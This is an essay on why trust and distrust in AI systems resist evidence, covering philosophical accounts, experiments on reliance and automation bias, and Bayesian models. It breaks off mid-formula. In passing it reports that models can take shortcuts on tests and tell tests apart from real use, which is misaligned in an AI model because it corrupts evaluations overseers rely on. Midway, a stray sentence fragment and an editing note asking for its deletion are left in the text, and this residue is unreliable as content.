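# Self-confirming and evidence-resistant trust in AI systems

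## What trust is, and what it means for trust to resist evidence

Trust in an AI system is the attitude of counting on it to do what one expects, with something to lose if it does not. Most people form a view of an AI system before they see any test of it, based on the maker's reputation, what colleagues say, other software they have used, or a general inclination to trust or distrust machines. Test results often correct that view less than they should. Sometimes the view also influences which results people see, so the evidence seems to support it whether or not it is correct. All of this can happen with distrust as easily as with trust.

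### A failed test and no change

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI assistant for sales tax questions and is confident in its answers. One morning she reads in a trade magazine that the assistant got 30 of 100 tax questions wrong in a test. That afternoon she uses it as before. Her behavior has at least four possible explanations, so it is not necessarily blind faith.

She may never have taken in the result. Perhaps she skimmed the article, thought it was about another product, or soon forgot it. In that case, her trust has not resisted any evidence, because she never absorbed any.

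She may have had good reason to discount the result. For example, the magazine may have tested last year's version on another country's tax law, while she may have compared two hundred of the assistant's answers with the official tables and found three errors. In that case, her own record is much better evidence about the tool she uses than the magazine's test is.

She may have discounted the result without good reason. This looks the same from outside, and she may even give the same excuse ("that was the old version"). The difference is in how she would have treated the opposite result. If she would have taken 97 right answers out of 100 as proof that she had been right, without asking about the version, then she raises the objection only when a result counts against her trust.

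Or she may believe the result and keep using the assistant anyway. She now thinks it is wrong fairly often, but her tax return is due on Friday and nobody at the tax office answers the phone. This can be reasonable, because belief comes in degrees while using a tool is mostly a yes-or-no choice. Her opinion of the assistant can fall a good deal before another option becomes better.

A clearer article would help the bookkeeper who missed the result, but not the one who believed it and had no alternative. A researcher who records only what people do after bad news cannot tell these cases apart. The researcher must also ask what the bookkeeper understood the result to be, what she thought of the assistant before and after, and what she would have made of a good score from the same magazine.

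### The basic terms

Trustworthiness is the property of a system that would make trust in it correct, and it doesn't depend on what users think of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the one trusted. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, add that people judge a system from limited cues, so it can be more or less trustworthy than it seems.

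Some philosophers argue that people can't trust machines, because trust exposes a person to betrayal, and an alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be right, but note that people talk and act as if they do trust machines. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The dispute matters little here, because people can count on a machine too much or too little, whatever that attitude is called.

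Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person says about trusting it. A default belief is someone's view of a system's trustworthiness before they see evidence about that system. Everyone has to start with some default belief, and one based on long experience with similar systems may be a good one.

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task in hand. The task matters because an assistant that is excellent on tax rates may be poor at adding up a column. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith et al., 2025) reviews Lee and See's older model of trust in automation, in which too much trust leads to misuse of a system and too little leads to disuse. In the same model, "resolution" is how much trust changes when the system's capabilities change. When resolution is low, a large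 change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Calibration and responsiveness to evidence do not always go together. Someone who trusts every assistant completely will be well calibrated, by luck, when using a nearly perfect one. A careful reader of forged test reports has good grounds for trusting a system that does not deserve it. So one can learn little about a person's judgment from a trust score alone. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, points out that one also has to know whether the person's trust changes with evidence about performance.

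### Reported trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust either by asking people about it or by watching what they do. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) did both with the same people. Its 298 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each saw the records of 15 students (grades, exams passed, family background, tuition debt) and an AI prediction of whether each student would graduate or drop out, then gave their own final prediction. The researchers scripted the AI predictions so that four of the 15 were wrong, and participants didn't learn how they had done until the end. About half the participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's prediction, which let the researchers count how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about how reliable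 and competent the system seemed.

Participants went along with the AI in 73 per cent of cases. Their reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both their rate of agreement and their switching (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure them separately.

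I think is not available in the third person, but the coefficient alone does not quite carry that conclusion.

*(Drafting slip: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above. The text continues here.)*

The coefficient alone does not quite support that conclusion, because fifteen yes-or-no choices are a noisy measure of agreement. If every participant had had the same 73 per cent chance of agreeing in every case, luck alone would have spread their agreement rates with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the observed figure was 12.5. Some cases were surely easier than others, so luck explains less of the spread than this suggests, but noise of this kind still weakens any correlation. The stakes were also imaginary, which may have weakened the link between what people thought and what they did. A better argument for the conclusion is that participants who would have reached the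 AI's answer unaided can agree with it without trusting it.

Other work finds that stated trust and behavior can differ in both directions. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but do not use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy but still revise their moral judgments on its advice. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

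In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row with some participants, and for the right answer with others. Nobody learned which answers were correct. Asked afterwards how often the assistant had been wrong, people with the bad assistant gave it 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the good one. Yet on a fifth question that participants felt unsure about, the bad assistant persuaded 89 per cent of them and the good one 90 per cent. Perhaps people were faintly aware of the errors but didn't act on that awareness. Jones and colleagues also consider the reverse, that people's history of going along with the assistant influenced their later ratings of it.

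### Trust that resists evidence and trust that shapes it

Evidence-resistant trust is trust that changes less than the available evidence warrants. The bookkeeper who asks about the version only when the score is bad is an example. Distrust can resist evidence too, as when a colleague of hers gives up on AI after one invented citation and dismisses every later good result as marketing.

Trust that changes little in response to evidence is not necessarily irrational, because the evidence may warrant only a small change. A test provides strong evidence when a reliable system and an unreliable one would probably get different results. If the questions are so hard that both would fail, a failure should not change anyone's trust. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, expresses this relationship precisely. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be reasonable to keep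 trusting a system despite strong evidence against it.

Many tests of AI systems are weak in this sense. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models can use shortcuts to pass multiple-choice tests and increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Good scores on such tests should also be given less weight. Anyone who accuses a user of ignoring a result should therefore explain how strong that evidence was.

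Self-confirming trust affects which evidence a person sees, or how they read it, so that later evidence seems to support it. Suppose the bookkeeper checks only the answers that look odd to her. She misses plausible errors, and at the end of the year she remembers the assistant as hardly ever wrong. Her feedback is selective because she gets it only on the answers she chose to check. Distrust can work the same way, and may be harder to correct. Her colleague never opens the assistant, so he never sees it get anything right, whereas the tax office may eventually tell her about an error she missed.

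Self-fulfilling trust makes the trusted party more trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible. With software, the effect depends on what people do. A firm that relies on an assistant may pay staff to log its mistakes and press the supplier to fix them, which improves the assistant. The belief that the assistant is trustworthy then becomes true, whereas in self-confirming trust the belief can stay false for years.

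### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It protects any existing view, so it can sustain both the bookkeeper's trust and her colleague's distrust. Everett and colleagues connect it to trust in AI through people's motives, saying that people often reason like lawyers with a case to make and may trust a system more readily when its output suits them.

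Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The term does not cover under-reliance. In aviation and monitoring work, people miss problems that the automated system fails to flag and act on its bad advice. Bengio and colleagues report evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and say that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

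In one randomised experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effort finding suggests that automation bias doesn't require a firm belief about the AI, because wanting to save effort is enough. The attitude finding is consistent with default beliefs shaping reliance, but the experiment didn't assign participants their attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

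Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act has no similar requirement for settled distrust, which can lead an overseer to wrongly override a good system.

### Who holds these beliefs, and what they see

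Users see the system's output but much less often find out whether it is true. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they do not already know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes. Some questions, such as those about history or a quarrel with a friend, never get a definite answer.

Operators (the firms, hospitals and public bodies that deploy a system) see usage figures, complaints and whatever the supplier sends them. Usage figures may not reflect trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise software-engineering research, some of it by employees of companies that sell AI coding tools, for equating trust with a high rate of accepted suggestions. A developer may accept a suggestion because of a deadline, and acceptance does not show that the code was good. Chat records are also limited.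 *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they document what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

Developers know the most about a model, including what data it was trained on, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests. But their tests before release often fail to predict how the model behaves in use, and they have a commercial interest in how people judge it.

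Regulators depend heavily on what developers disclose. Much of this reaches them in evaluation reports, such as system cards and audits, which describe a system's test results for users, operators or regulators. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have begun to require more disclosure and incident reporting, but say these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be. They also warn against reading too much into a clean result from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, because testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

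## Philosophical accounts of why trust resists evidence

Most philosophical work on trust is about trust between people. Philosophers have long noticed that someone who trusts a friend handles bad news about that friend differently than a stranger would, and they disagree about whether this is a fault. Some of their arguments depend on features of friendship that software lacks, but others would apply even to trust in an object such as a climbing rope, and so to trust in an AI system.

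### The accused friend

In *Trust and Rationality* (1987), Judith Baker considers a person whose friend faces a criminal charge (spying, in the version that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* recalls). The person listens to the accusers and does not deny the facts they present. But she starts from the conviction that her friend is honest, so she concludes that the facts must have some innocent explanation, even if she has no idea yet what it is. She treats what others regard as evidence against him as something that still needs explaining, so it doesn't reduce her confidence.

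A user can reason the same way about an AI system. If the bookkeeper is sure that her assistant is good at tax law, she can conclude from a score of 70 out of 100 that something was wrong with the questions, even if she doesn't know what.

Karen Jones (a philosopher, not the Jones of the experiment with consistently wrong assistants) offers a different explanation in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). She defines trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the person will respond well to the thought that they are being counted on. This optimism is closer to an emotion than to an estimate. Emotions direct attention and make some interpretations come to mind more readily than others, as when a frightened person walking home at night hears footsteps in every noise. If trust works similarly, people who trust a colleague will notice the good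 work and blame a missed deadline on bad luck. When they then weigh the evidence, they consider only what they noticed, as they first interpreted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Baker and Karen Jones (1996, 2019) for the view that trust gives people "blinkered vision".

To change her mind, Baker's truster would need a reason to doubt her starting conviction, because she already has all the facts. Karen Jones's truster may reason perfectly well from a skewed set of facts, so a complete log of the colleague's mistakes might be enough. Goodwill doesn't apply when the bookkeeper trusts a tax assistant, but optimism about the assistant's competence could still steer the bookkeeper's attention.

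### Trust as a disposition not to ask

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that requires no view about anyone's goodwill, so people can have it towards ropes, ladders, search engines and the ground. To trust something in this sense is to not question that it will do its job. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will work with a second disposition to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. Nguyen takes this structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Nguyen argues that people need to leave some things unquestioned because their time and attention are limited.

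He gives an example from his own life. Another driver lost control on a country highway and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. Novice climbers know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, and they are already hanging from one, yet they cannot stop worrying about it. One trainer cures this by having them fall again and again until it bores them. In both examples, a person's opinion and reliance stay much the same while their trust changes.

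On this account, trust resists evidence because the truster is disposed not to start deliberating. Nguyen stresses that this differs from discounting evidence while deliberating. Reasons can overcome the disposition, but they have to be much stronger than reasons that merely count against the belief. One uneven paving stone does not make people wary of pavements. Similarly, one wrong answer from an AI assistant may make a user doubt that answer, or that topic, without changing her general habit of trusting the assistant.

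Nguyen gives the example of Esi, a memory researcher who thinks human memory is unreliable, including her own. Yet she goes to the doctor at the time she remembers without wondering whether she has it right. Nguyen says she still trusts her memory, because doubting a source in general is different from doubting what it delivers on a particular occasion. This distinction matters for evaluation reports, which mostly contain general facts, such as an error rate over 100 questions. A user could believe a report, repeat it to colleagues and then accept the next answer without questioning it. This might be why people in the experiment with consistently wrong assistants rated the bad one as wrong more often but followed it just as readily, though the results would look the same if they had weighed the advice before following it.

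Nguyen also points out that a service like Google Search can change how it works without its users knowing. Someone who has stopped asking whether a system is reliable will not start again just because the developer has replaced the model behind it, so they may go on trusting the system after that trust is no longer justified.

An experiment could try to distinguish users who trust an AI without questioning it from users whose optimism distorts how they read the evidence. Before each decision, half the participants would estimate how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong. If Nguyen is right, this question alone should bring their reliance closer to what the published error rate warrants, because nothing in his account distorts how people weigh the evidence once they start. If optimism is distorting their reading of it, the question should help much less.

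### Distrust

Distrust also tends to persist. Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, cites Trudy Govier's observation that people who distrust someone tend to be suspicious even of good behaviour and read it as misleading, so they take signs of honesty as signs of cunning. According to Karen Jones's later work, which D'Cruz also cites, distrust can outlast the belief that supported it, so that someone sincerely calls another person trustworthy but is still too anxious to rely on them. Jones adds that distrust spreads from its original target to others nearby, as when one vivid case turns people against a whole group.

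D'Cruz also argues that distrust can damage the person who is distrusted. He draws on an essay by the philosopher Laurence Thomas about strangers' fear of black men in the United States. A man who cannot prove himself to others has less reason to try, and he gets fewer chances to learn that he deserves their trust. D'Cruz calls this effect self-confirming, but it is really self-fulfilling, because the distrust makes the man less trustworthy than he would have been.

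The argument about interpretation applies directly to AI systems, but the argument about discouragement does not, because software cannot be discouraged. Someone convinced that AI companies exaggerate can take a low score as proof and a high score as a sign that the company trained its model on the test questions. Companies sometimes do this, so the suspicion is hard to fault in any single case. The problem becomes visible only across cases, when no possible score would count in the system's favour.

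Distrust can reasonably spread from one task to another. D'Cruz imagines that someone offers to wire your house and you distrust him to do it. If you suspect that he doesn't know the limits of his own competence, you also have reason to doubt his offer to do the plumbing. Similarly, an assistant that confidently invents a legal citation gives you reason to doubt its confidence on other subjects, but much less reason to doubt a different company's system for reading X-rays.

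D'Cruz's remedy is "humble trust", which starts from scepticism about one's own feelings of distrust. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2022), a poster that applies the idea to AI, suggests that many people distrust AI because they think it distrusts them. Systems that decide who is creditworthy, honest or eligible for bail are judging people's trustworthiness, and people fear being misjudged. If this hypothesis about the public's reasons is correct, an overall accuracy figure would do little to reassure such people, who want to know how often the system classes honest people as dishonest.

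### Whether resistance can be reasonable

Russell Hardin (2002) treats trust as a rough estimate of whether someone will prove trustworthy under certain conditions, which a person corrects as evidence arrives. Baker's truster may meet this standard, because years of friendship can give her evidence that the accusers lack, but Hardin's view rules out holding her confidence fixed whatever comes to light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that rational trust is always partial on this view, since someone who trusts completely is not open to contrary evidence. That may be a real problem in a marriage, but it hardly seems one with a tax assistant, which nobody needs to trust completely.

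One could defend trust that resists evidence by pointing to the good it does. Trusting a brother may be essential to a loving relationship with him, and trusting the doctors in an emergency room may help a patient stay calm. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that such benefits cannot be a person's reasons for full trust. Fully trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it, and people cannot believe something for reasons that they do not take to bear on its truth. The benefits of trusting someone have no bearing on whether that person will do what they are trusted to do. These benefits can therefore support acting as if one trusted, which Hieronymi calls entrusting, but not full trust.

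She illustrates the difference with a dinner appointment. You hear that all my friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening and doubt that I will keep our appointment, but you go to the restaurant anyway. When I arrive and learn of your doubt, I may reasonably complain that you didn't trust me, although you acted as a trusting person would.

The distinction is useful for institutions that adopt AI. A hospital with too few radiologists may have a good reason to use a system that reads scans, but the shortage is no evidence that the system reads them well. The hospital can entrust scans to the system while still doubting it, and can arrange extra checks because of those doubts. Managers make a mistake if their need for the system leads them to believe it is accurate. Hieronymi thinks such a belief is unstable, since a rational person who recognises where it came from will give it up, but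 the managers may never recognise this.

Nguyen's appeal to limited attention is a better defence for users of AI. If the bookkeeper had to deliberate over every answer, the assistant would save her no time. A habit of not questioning its answers seems reasonable when she has checked the system well in the past, its mistakes do little harm, and she has some way of hearing about changes to it. But this doesn't justify ignoring a test result she has already read, because considering it would take her only a few minutes.

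### Whether trust can make an AI system more trustworthy

Victoria McGeer (2008) defends trust that goes beyond the evidence without appealing to its usefulness. On her account, a teenager whose parents lend him the car notices their hope, begins to see himself as someone who could live up to it, and drives more carefully. If teenagers are likely to respond this way, the parents' expectation is likely to come true, and their trust is rational by the ordinary standard of truth. Hieronymi would reply that such hope is not full trust, and that the teenager could fairly complain about it. McGeer's argument also requires that the trusted party does in fact notice the trust and care about it.

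An AI model in ordinary use does not meet that condition. Its answers depend on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers its developer set by training it, and one user's trust does not change the weights. If she types that she has every confidence in the assistant, those words may make the answer better or worse, but they would have the same effect if she didn't mean them.

Trust could also make a system more trustworthy, though more slowly, if the developer trains later versions on users' ratings, corrections and complaints. This requires enough informative feedback, and a user who trusts in Nguyen's sense is a poor source of it. She does not question the answers, so she approves wrong ones along with right ones. Training on such approval could favour answers that merely sound convincing, in which case widespread trust would make the system less trustworthy. The most helpful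 users are probably those who rely on the system heavily and keep checking it, which Nguyen would not call trust.

Distrust could work the same way. If accountants avoid an assistant because they think it is bad at tax, its developer receives few corrections from the people best able to make them, and the next version may be no better at tax.

McGeer's mechanism might work on the developer's staff, who can notice that a hospital is counting on them and take more care. But a firm whose customers never complain has less reason to pay for fixes. Either way, a single user's trust gives her no reason to be confident in the version she is using, because her feedback is a tiny part of the total and any improvement comes later. The parents in McGeer's example, by contrast, influence the person they trust.

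### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers would say that the bookkeeper relies on her assistant but doesn't trust it, since software cannot betray her. The distinction between reliance and trust comes from Annette Baier (1986). Nguyen illustrates it with a colleague who passes your door every day at five to twelve, which you use as a signal to go and teach. If he doesn't appear one day, you may be disappointed but have no grounds for complaint, whereas you could feel betrayed if he had promised to knock.

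Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can trust only things that have wills, among which she included firms and governments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she also allowed for agents "natural or artificial", so her view excludes machinery but not necessarily every AI system. Katherine Hawley (2014) held that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Developers clearly make commitments, in contracts for example, but it is much less clear that models do.

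This suggests that apparent trust in a device is really trust in its maker. Nguyen discusses a view of this kind from Sanford Goldberg and replies that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work. Someone can therefore have a good opinion of an AI company without knowing whether its model is reliable on sales tax.

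The dispute makes little difference to whether people resist evidence about AI, since a climber can fail to question a rope whatever philosophers call her attitude. It makes more difference to how people can excuse that resistance. Suspicion can wrong a friend, and loyalty may be a reason to wait for his side of the story. If nobody can wrong a chatbot by doubting it, users lose that reason and have only the evidence and the effort of examining it to consider. Hieronymi remarks that someone who treats a friend's word as merely reliable evidence is treating her like a good thermometer, and so is not trusting her. That is a good way to treat an AI system, whose output deserves as much confidence as its record supports.

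Philosophers argue for these positions mostly from imagined cases, personal experience and a sense of how people use words like "betrayal". With such arguments they can distinguish a user who never asks whether a system is reliable from one who asks and explains the answer away, and they can judge when either is defensible. But the example of Esi shows only that a person could believe a general warning and ignore it in practice. Researchers need experiments and surveys to find out how many AI users resemble her, and how bad a test result has to be before they begin to ask.

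## Formal models of beliefs that survive contrary results

The philosophers' examples leave open how far a bad test result should lower someone's trust. Formal models use probabilities to calculate what a person should believe after seeing a result, given what she believed before. Researchers can also model a person who keeps trusting a bad system, or distrusting a good one, and check her reasoning for a mistake, though sometimes she has made none.

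A belief can survive contrary results because the believer holds it too firmly for one test to change it much, doubts the test, misreads the results, or never sees them.

### Strong default beliefs

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. Someone who thinks a system is trustworthy with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. When a result comes in, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from a trustworthy system divided by its probability from an untrustworthy one. Suppose 5 per cent of trustworthy systems and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would fail a test. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 1/16, so her odds drop to 1 to 4 and her probability to 0.20.

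Often the question is how accurate a system is, and a yes-or-no belief is too crude. The Beta–Bernoulli model handles this case. The user starts with an estimate p of how often the system is right and a number S for how firmly she holds that estimate. She treats her default belief as if it were a record of S earlier answers, a share p of them right, and adds the new answers to this imaginary record:

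posterior mean = (S·p + successes) / (S + trials)

A user's new estimate is the posterior mean. Suppose two users both expect an assistant to be right 90 per cent of the time, and both read that it got 60 of 100 questions right. The first has S = 10, so her prior counts as 10 imaginary answers, 9 of them right, and her new estimate is (9 + 60)/(10 + 100) = 69/110, or about 0.63. The second has S = 100, so her new estimate is (90 + 60)/(100 + 100) = 150/200, or 0.75. Both apply the same rule to the same report, but the second user lowers her estimate less because her prior has more weight.

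*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes S as a "stickiness" parameter. Researchers can estimate S by asking people in advance what their belief would be after a single wrong answer. Someone whose belief would drop from 0.90 to 0.82 has an S of 10, and someone whose belief would drop only to 0.89 has an S of 100.

Both users updated correctly, so any mistake is in S. An S of 100 is reasonable for someone who has checked about a hundred of the assistant's answers, but not for someone who has only seen an advertisement. Bayes' rule takes the default belief as given, so a person can follow it perfectly even if she had no good reason for that belief.

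Conservative updating is a separate fault in which a person moves her belief in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes from her own starting point. An observer can mistake it for a strong default belief. If the user with S = 10 moved only half as far as she should, she would end at 0.76, almost exactly where the user with S = 100 ended by updating correctly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports that people updated at about half the Bayesian rate, but that figure depends on the S assigned to each person. For participants whose answers gave no usable estimate, the main analysis used S = 10, with 5 and 20 tried as checks.

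The bookkeeper's own check found three errors in 200 answers, which gives her a p of 0.985 and an S of 200. Under the Beta–Bernoulli model, the magazine's score of 70 out of 100 should lower her estimate to 267/300, or 0.89. The model assumes that both sets of questions measured the same thing, because it treats every answer as an equally good sample of one fixed accuracy. If that were true, luck would almost never produce a gap as large as the one between 98.5 and 70 per cent. A sensible bookkeeper would therefore suspect that the magazine's test was different from hers, a possibility the model leaves out.

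### Doubts about the test

Concluding from a bad test score that an assistant is poor at tax requires assuming that the answer key was right and that the questions resembled real ones. Such assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses. Someone can respond to a bad result by giving up one of them and keeping her main belief. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, this is always possible, because a failed prediction shows that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false but not which one.

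In Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman sets out how someone who follows Bayes' rule would divide the blame. Write h for the main belief and a for the auxiliary hypothesis, and suppose that the result d would be impossible if both were true. If d affects h only by ruling out that combination, then

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)·P(h))

where P(a|h) is how likely the auxiliary hypothesis is if the main belief is true. With P(a|h) = 0.7, a person who started at 0.9 drops to 0.73, and a person who started at 0.5 drops to 0.23. The firmer believer loses about a fifth of her confidence, and the other loses more than half, although they think equally well of the test. Gershman stresses that this difference follows from the rule itself and requires no wish to protect the belief.

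Real test results seldom rule anything out completely, so a softer version is more useful. Return to the person with a 0.8 belief that a system is trustworthy, and to the test that 5 per cent of trustworthy systems and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would fail. Now add that the test may be invalid, in which case half of the systems of either kind fail it. If the test is 70 per cent likely to be valid, a trustworthy system fails with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. After a failure, her belief in the system is

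(0.8 × 0.185) / (0.8 × 0.185 + 0.2 × 0.71) = 0.51

Her confidence would have dropped to 0.20 if she had been certain the test was valid, and to 0.71 if she had thought it only 30 per cent likely to be valid.

The failure also lowers her belief that the test is valid, from 0.70 to 0.48, because overall she expected a failure 20 per cent of the time from a valid test and 50 per cent of the time from an invalid one. A pass would have raised that belief to 0.79. Thinking less of a test because of an unwelcome result is correct reasoning here, although it looks like bad faith.

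She does err if her view of the test depends on the result in any other way. Before the test, she should expect a 29 per cent chance of ending at 0.51 and a 71 per cent chance of ending at 0.92, which averages out at the 0.8 she started with. Suppose instead that she will judge the test only 30 per cent likely to be valid if the result is a failure, and certain to be valid if it is a pass. She will then end at 0.71 or 0.95. On her original estimate of how likely a failure is, that averages 0.88, so she can expect to become more confident just by ordering a test. The bookkeeper who asks about the version only when the score is bad makes this mistake. To avoid it, she would have to decide how good the test is before she sees the score.

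Following the rule does not guarantee a true conclusion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, called Vulcan, and died convinced that it existed. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the orbit. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times, and only further observation could show which planet was real.

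One can often test the auxiliary hypothesis directly. Gershman describes a dispute from the 1920s in which the physicist Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, supposedly from charged particles, and Rutherford's assistants did not. James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate when no particles could have been there. Similarly, someone who doubts a tax test could give it to experienced tax accountants. If they fail it too, the questions are probably flawed.

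### Misreading

People sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies for and against its power to deter crime, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Gershman cites later work that explains this without assuming that people are irrational. A reader who suspects researchers of biasing their findings can take an unwelcome study as further evidence of that bias.

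Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, count the same experiment as evidence that people misread results in favour of what they already think. They find an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) more convincing, because its groups did not differ until the researchers gave them different information. Students who were told that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off home put her reading at grade level 4.29, and those told that she came from a poor one put it at 3.90. Other students were told one or the other and then watched a video of the girl answering questions with mixed success. Although they all saw the same video, their ratings were 4.67 and 3.71 respectively, a gap more than twice as large.

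In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person starts out undecided between two hypotheses, one of which is true. She receives a series of signals, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability θ. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she has probability q of misreading each contrary signal as support for it. She reads supporting signals correctly. She doesn't know that she misreads signals, and she applies Bayes' rule to them as she perceives them.

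Suppose that the bookkeeper's assistant is not good enough for tax work but she has come to think it is, and that θ = 0.6. Of every 100 signs she gets about its quality, 40 are favourable and 60 are unfavourable. If she misreads a share q of the unfavourable ones, she perceives 40 + 60q favourable signs. Her false belief tends to grow when that number exceeds 50, which happens once q is greater than 1/6. In general, the condition is

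(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2, or q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

Rabin and Schrag prove the same threshold and also work out what happens above it. If each signal has a 60 per cent chance of being correct (θ = 0.6) and a person misreads at most one in six of the signals that contradict her belief (q ≤ 1/6), endless signals always leave her certain of the truth. If she misreads a quarter of them (q = 0.25), she has an 18 per cent chance of ending up certain of the falsehood, and if she misreads half (q = 0.5), a 34 per cent chance. The chance can't exceed 40 per cent for someone who starts undecided, because even if she misreads every contrary signal, her first signal is correct 60 per cent of the time and she keeps the belief it gives her.

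Few people start out undecided about an AI system. If the person starts with 60 per cent confidence in the false hypothesis, her chance of ending up certain of it rises to 32 per cent when q = 0.25 and to 72 per cent when q = 0.5. The two hypotheses are interchangeable in the model, so these numbers also apply to someone who starts with 60 per cent confidence that a good system is bad.

Rabin and Schrag say that a milder assumption, that people merely overlook contrary evidence, would have the same general effect as assuming that they misread it as favourable. But people would have to overlook evidence more often than they would have to misread it. If the bookkeeper overlooks a share q of the 60 unfavourable signs, she weighs the remaining 60(1 − q) against the 40 favourable ones, so her false belief grows only if q exceeds 1/3.

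Rabin and Schrag identify exactly where the believer in this model errs. A teacher can reasonably interpret an unclear exam answer in light of what she knows about the student. Her mistake is to then count the resulting grade as new evidence of the student's ability. Rabin and Schrag quote Karl Popper's anecdote about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained the case of a child he had never met and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Likewise, the bookkeeper may reasonably assume that a confusing answer is probably right, since most of the assistant's answers have been. But if she adds it to her tally of right answers, she uses her opinion of the assistant as evidence for that same opinion.

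Someone who knows that another person misreads evidence in this way should discount that person's confidence, and occasionally conclude the opposite. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the person has counted four signals for a hypothesis and three against. She thinks the odds are 3 to 1 in favour. But she has probably held her view almost from the start, so most of her favourable signals are weak evidence, while she perceived the three contrary ones despite her bias, so they are genuine. The correct odds are 0.63 to 1, so the hypothesis is probably false. Such cases are rare in the model because a person this biased seldom perceives mixed evidence, and overall her best guess is still right more often than wrong.

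The model implies, however, that a long-time sceptic who has just begun to trust a system is likely to trust it too little. He probably misread some of its successes while he was a sceptic, so he has better evidence for the system than he realises.

### Selective feedback

A user can read every result correctly and still go wrong if some results never reach her. Suppose that an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and that the bookkeeper notices 30 per cent of its errors. In 100 answers it makes 20 errors, she notices 6, and she counts the other 94 answers as right. In general,

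apparent accuracy = 1 − (1 − accuracy) × share of errors noticed

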